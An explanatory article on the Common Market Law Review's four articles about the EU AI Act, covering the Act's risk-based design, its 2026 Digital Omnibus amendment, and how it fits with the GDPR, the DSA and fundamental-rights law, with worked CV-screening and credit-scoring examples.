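# The Common Market Law Review and its analyses of the EU AI Act

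## What is the Common Market Law Review, and what has it published on the AI Act?

The *Common Market Law Review* is a peer-reviewed journal of European Union law. The Europa Institute of Leiden University and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law founded it in 1963. "Common Market" was the everyday name for the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. Kluwer Law International publishes six issues a year. Since 2022 the journal has published four articles on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

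According to the statement of aims printed in its February 2026 issue, the *Common Market Law Review* is for academics and practitioners. It aims to help people understand and implement EU law in the Member States and to spread legal thinking about it. The version on Leiden University's page for the journal has "analysis" instead of "implementation". The printed wording fits the contents better, since much of each issue is useful to someone arguing a case.

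Eight law professors make up the editorial board. According to Leiden University's *Editors and Advisory Board*, they work in Munich, Florence, Liverpool, Tilburg, Edinburgh, Milan and Leiden, and the managing editor, Anna Krisztián, is also at Leiden. The fourteen-member advisory board includes Francis Jacobs and Eleanor Sharpston, both former Advocates General at the Court of Justice of the European Union (Advocates General give the judges independent opinions before they decide). Allan Rosas and Christiaan Timmermans, both former judges of that court, sit on the emeritus board. The journal therefore has close links to the court that will have the final say on how to interpret the AI Act.

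An issue usually opens with editorial comments on a current matter, followed by articles, notes on recent judgments and book reviews. In 2025 the articles ran from about 25 to 50 pages each. Some issues end with a survey of literature, which lists recent writing on EU law in this and other journals by subject. The April issue also has a regular item on a prize for young academics (*Common Market Law Review*, 2025, 2026).

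### Doctrinal analysis

Most of the articles are doctrinal, meaning that they use treaties, legislation and judgments to work out what the law is and whether it is coherent.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a bank turned down an applicant after a German credit agency had computed a score for them. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and had not taken the decision. The Court of Justice held that computing the score was itself the automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The Court relied on the broad meaning of "decision" and on the fact that the applicant would otherwise have to ask the bank for an explanation, although the bank generally does not know how the agency computes its scores.

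A doctrinal author would then turn to Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses certain AI systems to take a decision about them. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. For the same refused loan, then, the GDPR makes the agency responsible and the AI Act makes the bank responsible. Under Article 86(3), however, the AI Act's right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it fills whatever gap the GDPR leaves. The size of that gap depends on how broadly one reads the judgment, a question that an article could discuss at length.

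This method can show that a right exists and how far it extends, but surveys and fieldwork are needed to find out how many refused applicants ever receive a usable explanation. Articles of this kind also cannot show whether the AI Act makes AI systems safer.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The Act sorts AI by what it is used for and attaches heavier duties to riskier uses. Lawyers call this a risk-based approach.

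The highest risk tier covers practices that Article 5 forbids outright, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and emotion recognition at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only under narrow exceptions.

Most of the Act's text covers high-risk AI systems, the tier below the prohibited practices. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. It is also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, marking students, judging creditworthiness, assessing asylum claims or helping a court to apply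 the law. An Annex III system is exempt if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system or putting it into use, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this check itself. A provider that follows harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law.

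Transparency duties also apply to some lower-risk systems. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act imposes hardly any duties on nearly all other systems, such as spam filters.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models on which others build their applications. Their providers must document the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The fine for a forbidden practice can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

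The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models and national authorities in August 2025, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The general date of application was 2 August 2026, when the duties for Annex III systems had also been due to begin.

The Annex III duties did not take effect on the original deadline because the EU first amended the Act through *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament, Council and Commission reached a political deal on 7 May 2026, and the amendment followed in July, shortly before the old deadline. The main change, as Chambers record, was to move the Annex III duties to December 2027. In the preamble, the EU explains the changes as a response to "certain implementation challenges" and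 asks authorities to avoid overlaps and conflicting interpretations.

The Omnibus also softened the duty on companies to see that their staff understand AI. Under the new wording, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, companies need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A new Article 4a deals with the use of sensitive personal data. According to Chambers, the May deal also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector-specific law protects people at least as well. But the Omnibus tightened the Act by adding prohibitions aimed at AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

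The journal's articles from 2022 and 2025 all came out before the amendment, and the earliest of them came out before the Act itself.

### The articles on the Act

The first article was *The European Risk-Based Approaches* by Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn (2022). It compares the Commission's April 2021 proposal with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries and platforms. In February 2025 Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit published *The EU AI Act*, whose subtitle places the law between "the rock of product safety and the hard place of fundamental rights". Marion Ho-Dac published *The EU AI Act and the Challenge of Protecting Fundamental Rights* that October. The fourth article, *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026), is about pre-emption, in which a Member State loses the power to legislate on a matter because EU law already covers it.

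| Article | Volume and pages | Question | Answer in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Gregorio and Dunn (2022) | 59, 473–500 | How do the GDPR, the DSA and the proposed AI Act each regulate by risk? | They give the job of judging risk to different actors, in pursuit of a common constitutional aim. |
| Almada and Petit (2025) | 62, 85–120 | Can product-safety law protect fundamental rights? | Only with difficulty, because the two call for different tools. |
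| Ho-Dac (2025) | 62, 1299–1336 | How well does the Act protect fundamental rights? | Its product-safety design makes that protection hard to deliver. |
| *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026) | 63(4), pre-publication | What does the Act do to the powers of Member States? | It displaces national rules on almost all AI systems and regulates only a fraction of them. |

The journal had already published on related subjects. Philipp Hacker wrote on algorithmic discrimination in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and Martin Eifert, Axel Metzger and colleagues examined the proposals for the DSA and the Digital Markets Act in *Taming the Giants* (2021). Other articles bear on the AI Act indirectly. The February 2025 issue that contains Almada and Petit's article also has one by Zachariah Davies and Arnaud Van Waeyenberge on the rule of law and harmonised standards, on which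 much of the Act's high-risk regime depends. *Greening AI?* (2024), by A. Pérez Victorio, E. Celeste and A. Quintavalla, deals with sustainable digital products. In April 2026 the *Common Market Law Review* published an article by Alexandra Karaiskou and Niovi Vavoula on the remedies open to people when EU migration and security databases are used to help decide their cases.

### How much attention the Act gets

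Two of the 29 articles the journal published in 2025 (7 per cent) are about the AI Act. Going by titles, no other single regulation or directive received more than one article that year. The journal covers all of EU law. Its August issue (*Common Market Law Review*, 2025) had articles on asylum, trade policy, foreign subsidies and public procurement, and its December issue (*Common Market Law Review*, 2025) had articles on defence, borders, collective bargaining and sanctions against Member States.

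None of the 34 articles in the first three issues of the *Common Market Law Review* in 2026 is about the Act, which brings the share since February 2025 down to two in 63, or 3 per cent. That figure is a little misleading, because the February 2026 issue was devoted to 22 short essays, mostly on the EU's values and its place in the world. One of them, by Anastasia Iliopoulou-Penot, defends what she calls the European Digital Constitution. Without that issue, the share is about one in twenty. *Legal Imaginations*, the next article on the Act, is assigned to the fourth issue of the year.

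The editors have not discussed the Act in their editorial comments. Leiden University's *Editorial comments* page lists the titles from February 2025 to February 2026, which cover subjects including competition policy, border control, European defence and Gaza. The next two comments, in April and June 2026, were about a ruling against Poland and the principle of sincere cooperation. None of the 28 case notes printed between February 2025 and June 2026 names the Act in its title either, probably because a case note needs a judgment and the duties most likely to lead to litigation do not apply yet.

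The *Common Market Law Review*'s *Survey of Literature* gives an idea of the work on the AI Act published elsewhere. The February 2025 survey lists seven works that name the Act in their titles, counting two that use its German names, and the August 2025 survey lists eight. Almada and Petit's article is in both, so the two surveys together list 14 different works from 12 journals. The total number of works on the Act must be higher, since an article can discuss it without naming it in the title.

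The compilers classified these works inconsistently. In February they filed Almada and Petit under digital economy and technology, and in August under consumer policy. The August survey also prints the same list under both "Fundamental rights" and "Industrial policy and technology", so four works on the Act appear twice. This looks like a mistake, because an article on industrial policy in Europe's peripheries also appears under fundamental rights.

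Most of the articles in the other journals are about the Act's effect on a single field. The February survey includes articles on copyright and the electricity grid; the August one adds banking supervision, world trade law and the exceptions for AI in tax enforcement. The four articles in the *Common Market Law Review* are instead about the Act as a whole, and how it fits with the EU's other laws, fundamental rights and the powers of the Member States.

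## How does the AI Act's risk-based design compare with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act?

All three laws make a company's duties depend on risk, but they differ in who assesses it. Under the GDPR, the organisation that uses personal data mostly assesses the risk itself. The text of the AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories. The Digital Services Act sorts online services by type and size, then leaves the largest platforms to work out what dangers they create and how to reduce them.

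De Gregorio and Dunn compared the risk-based designs of the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in a 2022 Common Market Law Review article, which won the journal's 2021 Prize for Young Academics. The AI Act and the DSA were both still proposals at the time.

### Risk regulation and risk-based regulation

The article uses "risk" in its technical sense, which combines the probability of a harm with its size. Following the legal scholar Claudia Quelle, De Gregorio and Dunn distinguish two ways a law can use risk, and the AI Act uses both. In risk regulation, the risk is what the law is meant to control, as when a law limits a pollutant. In risk-based regulation, risk determines where duties and enforcement should be heaviest, as when food inspectors visit restaurants with a bad record more often.

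Neither term specifies how much risk to accept. A regulator can try to remove all risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance it against the cost of regulating. De Gregorio and Dunn think the EU's digital laws take the last approach.

### From bottom-up to top-down

The GDPR puts the main burden on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must assess the risks of its own processing, choose safeguards to match, and be able to prove that they are adequate. If the processing is likely to create a high risk, the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how to address them. Controllers have a wide choice of methods but are accountable for the results. De Gregorio and Dunn call this approach bottom-up.

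The label is slightly oversimplified. Article 35(3) of the GDPR requires an impact assessment in some cases whatever the controller thinks, for example when extensive automated profiling leads to decisions that seriously affect people. De Gregorio and Dunn quote this rule in a footnote, but it does not change their classification.

The DSA has four nested classes: all intermediary services, hosting services, online platforms (which make their users' content public), and very large online platforms (which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU). Each class adds duties to those of the one before. De Gregorio and Dunn call the DSA a hybrid because the law decides which class a company belongs to, but a very large platform must itself assess the "systemic" risks of its service every year and choose proportionate measures against them.

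They describe the AI Act as the most top-down of the three. The proposal listed the forbidden practices and high-risk uses, and it gave the Commission, not companies, the criteria for extending the high-risk list. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks themselves, which resembles the GDPR, but the detailed requirements left them only "residual" room for manoeuvre.

The DSA and the AI Act are both structured like pyramids, but the DSA gives the riskiest companies the most say in how to reduce risk, while the AI Act allows less choice in higher risk categories. This difference is probably the most useful observation in the article, because the phrase "risk-based approach" hides it.

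### One constitutional project

De Gregorio and Dunn worry that the different approaches to risk in the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act could fragment the law and harm the internal market and the rule of law. But they think all three share the aim of protecting fundamental rights and democratic values without stifling innovation.

They call this "optimizing constitutionalism", a term from Adrian Vermeule's book *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). Its opposite, precautionary constitutionalism, calls for maximum precautions against a feared harm, while the optimizing kind also weighs the drawbacks of those precautions. A precautionary law might ban software that ranks job applicants because it may discriminate, whereas an optimizing law would allow the software with safeguards that still leave it worth using. On this view, all three laws balance rights against economic freedom,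 but they differ in who does the balancing. Under the GDPR, the controller does it. Under the DSA, the legislature and the platforms share the task, and under the AI Act, it falls mainly to the Commission.

De Gregorio and Dunn offer two explanations for why the task of assessing risk moved from companies towards lawmakers. The first is that the Commission's justice department handled the GDPR, while its department for digital networks developed the Digital Services Act and the AI Act under a later Commission. They put more weight on the second, a general turn from liberal, market-led policy to a more interventionist one, and see the same turn at the Court of Justice. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court left search engines to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in information, but in the two *Schrems* judgments (2015 and 2020), it struck down the arrangements for sending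 personal data to the United States.

This parallel is weak. Only the Court can declare an EU decision invalid, so the Court could not have left the *Schrems* question to companies. The first *Schrems* judgment also predates the GDPR, which is supposed to represent the earlier, liberal stage.

The claim that the three laws share a purpose is safer but not very informative. Any EU law that harmonises a digital market has to respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights, so almost any such law could count as a balance between markets and rights. The spectrum from bottom-up to top-down is more informative, since a reader can check each law's place on it against the text of that law.

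### A CV-screening tool under the three laws

Suppose a job platform with 50 million monthly users in the EU builds a tool that scores CVs and ranks the applicants for employers. A private company uses the ranking to choose whom to interview. De Gregorio and Dunn give CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

| | GDPR | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the tool is risky? | Mostly the platform and the employer, each for the processing it controls | The law classes the platform as very large; the platform decides whether the tool creates a systemic risk | The law, which lists tools for filtering or evaluating job applicants |
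| Who must act? | Platform and employer | Platform | Platform as provider, employer as deployer |
| What must they do? | Assess the impact, add safeguards, inform applicants and answer their requests | Assess systemic risks every year, reduce them and undergo an independent audit | Platform: manage risks, check the training data, document the tool and assess its conformity. Employer: follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool and inform applicants |
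| Who supervises? | National data protection authorities | The Commission | The Commission for the platform, a national authority for the employer |
| Do the duties apply yet? | Yes | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) splits supervision under the AI Act. It gives the Commission power over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, but only over their providers and over deployers that belong to the same company.

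Suppose the tool ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. Under the GDPR, the platform and the employer should have foreseen this and guarded against it. If the employer relies heavily on the score, the reasoning in *SCHUFA Holding* would probably make the platform answerable for the automated decision. Under the DSA, the platform has to consider whether the tool discriminates on a scale that matters to society, which takes more than a wrong to one applicant. Under the AI Act, the tool is on the high-risk list, so the platform must examine its data for bias before putting the tool on the market, without anyone having to decide whether the tool is dangerous.

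### How the final AI Act fits the spectrum

The adopted Act still fixes the main categories by law, but the legislature added several elements that move it towards the middle of the spectrum.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and it lets the provider judge whether its system qualifies. A platform could claim the exemption for a tool that only converts CVs into a standard format, but not for the ranking tool, because scoring applicants is profiling, which the exemption does not cover. According to the European Parliament and Council, the Omnibus simplifies the EU database entry for providers that claim the exemption, but they must still register, document their assessment before the system goes on the market, and give it to authorities on request. Because the provider must apply conditions set by the legislature, it has much less freedom than a controller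 has under the GDPR.

The fundamental rights impact assessment, which was also absent from the proposal, resembles the GDPR more closely because the deployer has to identify the risks of its own use. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers. A city council that used the CV tool would have to carry out the assessment, but the private employer in the example would not.

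The rules on general-purpose models depart furthest from the top-down design. The law sets the conditions under which a model counts as posing systemic risk, but the provider must identify and reduce those risks. The DSA treats very large platforms similarly. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that the two sets of duties form a regulatory model of their own. They require companies to protect things that the law hardly defines, such as "civic discourse" in the DSA or "society as a whole" in the AI Act. In Palumbo's reading, both laws also let companies choose which of the identified risks to reduce, under the Commission's supervision. One difference is that a platform qualifies by its number of users, whereas a model can qualify by its capabilities even if few people use it.

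Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act all move risk assessment from public authorities to private companies, because the companies hold the data and understand the systems. They describe the AI Act as a mixture of top-down bans and more flexible, performance-based rules, whereas De Gregorio had presented it in 2022 as the high point of the top-down approach.

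The newer description fits general-purpose models well. It fits the CV tool less well, because the law has already classified the tool and the private employer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. The AI Act is better understood as several regimes in one law. The high-risk list is mostly top-down, and the rules on systemic risk are close to the DSA's.

### How the three laws apply together

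A company must follow each of these laws that applies to it. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR in force, apart from two exceptions in the Act. Article 2(5) preserves only the DSA's rules on when an online service is liable for what its users do or post, so it does not settle how the AI Act's duties to manage risk fit with the DSA's.

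In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study of such overlaps commissioned by the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that each law is well targeted on its own, but that together they are very complex. A use of AI that needs a fundamental rights impact assessment will often also need a data protection impact assessment, but the two differ in scope, procedure and supervisor. Transparency and record-keeping duties also overlap. It is unclear how a company should honour a request to correct or erase personal data after a model has been trained on them, for instance if an applicant wants the platform to delete a CV that it used to train the tool.

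Graux and colleagues recommend that authorities issue joint guidance and recognise each other's assessments, and that the EU later consider merging and simplifying its digital laws. Their brief was to find options that would help Europe build a competitive AI industry, so they naturally concentrate on the burden on companies. Article 27(4) of the AI Act already reduces some of the duplication by letting a deployer build on its data protection assessment, so the city council would not have to start from scratch.

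The overlap with the DSA is harder to resolve. According to Palumbo, under a recital of the AI Act, a very large platform with embedded AI is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties if it manages its systemic risks as the DSA requires, unless significant new risks emerge. On that reading, the presumption does not cover the separate duties for high-risk systems, such as the checks on training data.

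The Omnibus goes a little further. Its preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI embedded in a very large platform, although the Commission can still enforce the AI Act afterwards. The job platform could therefore begin with its DSA assessment but would still have to comply with the AI Act. The same recital lets authorities use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which is odd when the Commission enforces both laws against the same platform.

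### Article 4a and sensitive data

Article 4a is one of the two exceptions to the GDPR that Article 2(7) mentions, and it deals with a practical problem. To find out whether the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, someone usually has to know which applicants belong to it. But ethnic origin is among the "special categories" of data that the GDPR generally forbids organisations to use, along with health, religion and sexual orientation. (Sex is not on that list, so a test for bias against women does not need the exception.)

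The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. In the text given by Osborne Clarke, Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council justify this by arguing that deployers can cause bias too, and that bias also arises in systems outside the high-risk list, such as some tools for assessing applications for public permits.

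The organisation may use these data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit re-use, control and record access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed them.

In the example, both the platform and the employer could now test the ranking for ethnic bias. Only the platform could repair the tool, but the employer could not send the platform its sensitive data and would have to report its findings without that data. Article 4a also creates no duty to test, either for deployers or for systems that are not high-risk, so an employer that prefers not to know about bias can choose not to test.

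Article 4a does not fit neatly on De Gregorio and Dunn's spectrum. The legislature decided that fighting bias can justify an exception, and it set the conditions, but each company has to judge whether its own case meets them.

### Objections to the risk-based approach

Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, object to the risk-based approach itself. Leufer works for the digital rights organisation Access Now, and Hidvegi used to. Their abstract contrasts the AI Act with "rights-based" laws such as the GDPR and argues that the move away from rights makes the Act less able to protect people. The worry is understandable, because a company can reduce a risk to a level it considers tolerable, which gives people less to insist on than a right would.

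De Gregorio and Dunn would reply that the GDPR is itself risk-based, and that rights and risk have become "intimately connected" in EU law. A better reply is that the AI Act does not replace the GDPR. A rejected applicant can still ask for their data and, in many cases, contest an automated decision. The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains, which matters because applicants often do not know why they were rejected. Its outright bans also apply regardless of what a company considers tolerable.

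This reply is convincing for the three laws together, but less so for the AI Act alone, which gives the applicant little more than a right to an explanation and a chance to complain to an authority. Vargas and De Gregorio also concede that serious interference with rights may occur before regulators can step in. Leufer and Hidvegi's criticism of the Act therefore has merit, and anyone who wanted to weaken the GDPR because the AI Act now covers the same dangers would have to answer it.

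Ebers makes the opposite complaint in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the Act does not take risk seriously enough. He cites De Gregorio and Dunn for the idea that the Act seeks an optimal balance between innovation and protection, but argues that it fails to achieve one. In Ebers's view, the Act would need to weigh the benefits of AI as well as its harms, as EU law on medical devices does, and base its high-risk list on evidence. But the Commission admitted that good evidence of harm was scarce, and the final categories came out of political bargaining. The list also includes harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicates in a dataset, and providers must show that these deserve an exemption. Ebers also considers the amount of computation used to train a general-purpose model a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

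The disagreement is partly about what "risk-based" means. De Gregorio and Dunn call a law risk-based if it adjusts duties to risk, and Palumbo cites them for much the same idea of careful calibration. Ebers uses a stricter definition, which includes proof that the adjustment is right.

Vargas and De Gregorio offer the strongest defence of the Act. Regulators can measure air pollution in micrograms per cubic metre, but harm to fundamental rights has no such unit, so the legislature has to make a value judgement. A fixed list also lets companies know in advance which rules apply to them. Ebers accepts that the Commission can repair much of the Act by issuing guidelines and changing the list. When it changes the list, it must already consider a system's benefits as one factor among several.

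This defence is convincing for harms such as damage to democratic debate, but less so for the CV tool, because anyone with the right data can compare how often the tool shortlists applicants from different groups. Article 4a exists to let companies make that comparison. At least for hiring, it is reasonable to ask the Commission to collect such results and use them when it next reviews the list.

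## Can a product-safety law protect fundamental rights?

A product-safety law can only partly protect fundamental rights. It can make a company look for threats to people's rights before it sells a system, and reduce the ones it finds. It is much less suited to deciding whether someone has violated a right, because that depends on who used the system, on whom and for what reason. The two articles on the AI Act that the Common Market Law Review published in 2025 both start from this mixture of product safety and rights, but they differ on what it can achieve.

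### How EU product-safety law works

The EU's law on lifts, for example, sets essential requirements, which state a result without prescribing how to engineer it. One is that a lift must have devices to stop the car from falling freely if the power or a component fails.

Harmonised standards supply the technical detail, such as the tests those devices must pass. The Commission requests a standard from one of three private European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a lift built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but has to prove that it meets those requirements. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe using another method as a commercial risk that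 firms avoid, so a voluntary standard is close to compulsory in practice.

The product then goes through a conformity assessment. An independent organisation, called a notified body, checks lifts, while the makers of many simpler products check their own. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which allows the product to circulate throughout the EU without prior approval from a public authority. Market surveillance authorities in each country inspect products already on sale and can order a manufacturer to repair, withdraw or recall them.

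The system has well-known weaknesses even for physical products. Consumers often mistake the CE mark for a sign of quality, and Gornet and Maxwell cite the breast implants that carried the mark and were seriously defective.

### What the AI Act copies and what it adds

The Act follows this sequence closely for high-risk AI systems. Its rules on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy are the essential requirements, and in 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects to go with them. The provider assesses the system, signs the declaration and attaches the CE mark, and national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules. The EU chose this form largely because Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise the internal market.

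*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds all the usual features of product law in the proposed AI Act and calls only its repeated references to fundamental rights unusual. Under the final text, providers must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and the "serious incidents" they must report include breaches of EU law that protects those rights. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) describes the Act's duties on deployers as unique among product-safety laws.

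The AI Act applies a lighter check to systems that mainly threaten fundamental rights. The provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own work, whereas AI in a lift or a medical device generally gets an outside check. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, infer that the Act puts health and safety above fundamental rights. A more charitable explanation is that Europe already had experienced inspectors for lifts and medical devices but hardly any for fundamental rights.

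### Almada and Petit on why the mixture may fail

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that combining the legal traditions of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. In a summary of an earlier version, they warned more bluntly that the Act might protect neither safety nor rights enough. The abstract of the 2025 article lists three themes: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence.

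The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than the law. The Commission's 2021 proposal assumed that an AI system has a defined purpose, as a lift does. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything. Almada recounts that France and Germany wanted to spare their own start-ups, and that the dispute over such models nearly stopped the law from passing before the legislature agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models. The Omnibus is arguably another example, since the EU rewrote parts of the high-risk regime before its main duties took effect.

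Product-safety law copes with technological change by leaving the detail to standards, which are easier to update than legislation. A right such as non-discrimination is not tied to any technology, so it does not go out of date, but courts apply it one case at a time and usually after the harm has occurred.

The regulatory lens is the legal category lawmakers use to understand a problem, and it affects what they notice. Almada and Petit (2022) called this theme "a mismatch between means and ends" in the working paper that preceded the article. Almada explains that the legislature had to frame AI as a product in order to use product-safety law. Kaminski and Selbst object that many high-risk systems are better understood as parts of a bureaucracy.

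In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The tax authority's risk model used nationality as an indicator, which a check on the product could have caught. But officials also demanded that families repay whole allowances over small errors, and no test of the software would have revealed that policy.

Path dependence means that institutions tend to carry on as before. Product inspectors who take on the AI Act are therefore likely to keep looking for missing documents and faulty components. Almada also sees an advantage here, since product-safety authorities have decades of experience enforcing technical rules.

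Governments have some choice over who enforces the Act. Kaminski and Selbst, using a November 2024 survey of national plans, report that Finland intended to rely on ten existing market surveillance authorities and Italy on its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities. Human rights bodies also have a role. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) describes its own as joint supervision and has published an overview of the Act's rights provisions for regulators. The path dependence objection is therefore stronger in some countries than in others.

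As a remedy, the working paper proposed "some adjustments to the text and spirit" of the draft Act. By 2025 the Act was law, and Almada and Petit focused instead on its implementation and on future EU legislation.

### Ho-Dac on risk to fundamental rights

Marion Ho-Dac (2025), in *The EU AI Act and the challenge of protecting fundamental rights*, starts from the phrase "risk (of harm) to fundamental rights", which combines two traditions. "Risk" comes from product safety. "Fundamental rights" draws on the human rights-based approach, which developed in development work and international law and treats people as holders of rights that others have a duty to respect. According to the abstract, the Act may shape a new approach that joins the two and translates European public interests into the language of rights.

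Ho-Dac first identifies where the Act protects fundamental rights and interprets the Act's purpose in that light. The paper then assesses how companies and authorities could put this protection into practice and proposes concrete ways to make it effective. The argument is that the Act provides a basis for a new approach, but whether it works depends on how people apply it.

The GDPR already makes companies assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms", but it also gives individuals a long list of rights that they can enforce. The AI Act is new in bringing this idea into a product-safety law, built around CE marks, that gives individuals few such rights.

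Almada and Petit agree with Ho-Dac that the Act is a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights, and that it needs improvement. Almada and Petit see the two as still separate traditions whose different structures cause problems, but Ho-Dac thinks they may be merging into a third approach with its own logic.

The main issue is whether violating a right can be treated as a matter of more or less risk. Kaminski and Selbst agree with the sceptics, because the question in EU law is typically whether someone has violated a right, whereas product-safety law tolerates some measurable harm. They draw this contrast a little too sharply, since the Charter allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate, which also requires judges to weigh competing interests. But judges weigh the reasons for a particular interference, which is different from accepting a certain number of violations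 a year.

### A credit-scoring system that makes more mistakes about women

Suppose a bank buys a system that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Of the applicants who would repay, it wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the men and 8 per cent of the women. It does not use sex as an input, but it penalises short credit histories, which are more common among the women. (In reality a bank rarely knows these figures, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Assume that it ran a trial in which it lent to everyone.)

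If 8,000 men and 2,000 women who would repay apply, the system wrongly rejects 320 men and 160 women, or 4.8 per cent of these 10,000 people.

A safety assessor checks whether the system performs as specified and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the provider promised an error rate of at most 5 per cent, the system passes despite the gap, which the average hides because most applicants are men. The AI Act also requires the provider to examine its data for biases that may lead to discrimination and, where appropriate, to tell the bank how the system performs for particular groups. The gap of 4 percentage points should therefore appear in the paperwork. The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links this test to the principle in safety regulation that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable.

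A court applying the EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services would instead ask whether the bank can justify a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage. If it can't, the practice is indirect discrimination. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, so the case would probably depend on whether the practice was necessary, and the same 8 per cent error rate could be unlawful at one bank and lawful at another. A bank would probably lose if it could have cut the error rate for women to 5 per cent at little cost by also counting years of rent paid on time, but it might win if nothing else predicted repayment nearly as well.

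Ho-Dac's concept works well at the first stage because it gives the provider a legal reason to look for the gap and reduce it before any woman loses a loan, which a court cannot do. Almada and Petit's worry applies to the next stage, when an authority used to inspecting products has to decide what a documented gap means. For a bank, that authority is normally the financial supervisor, whose staff know a lot about bad loans but probably less about sex discrimination.

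A rejected applicant would also have trouble getting to court through the AI Act, and would do better to rely on the equality directive or the GDPR. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act, unlike the GDPR, creates no right to sue a provider or a supervisor, so fewer cases about rights may reach the Court of Justice. Some still will. For example, a court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice whether the Act's right to an explanation covers automatically generated phone bills.

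Kaminski and Selbst go too far in saying that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to back up the Act. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan.

### Can a standard settle the question?

A standard-setter who wanted to define a fair credit score would first have to choose a measure, because the same figures can support different conclusions. If a system approves 92 per cent of creditworthy women and 96 per cent of creditworthy men, it wrongly rejects women twice as often as men, which sounds bad. But the women's approval rate is also about 96 per cent of the men's, which would easily satisfy the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American regulators use in hiring.

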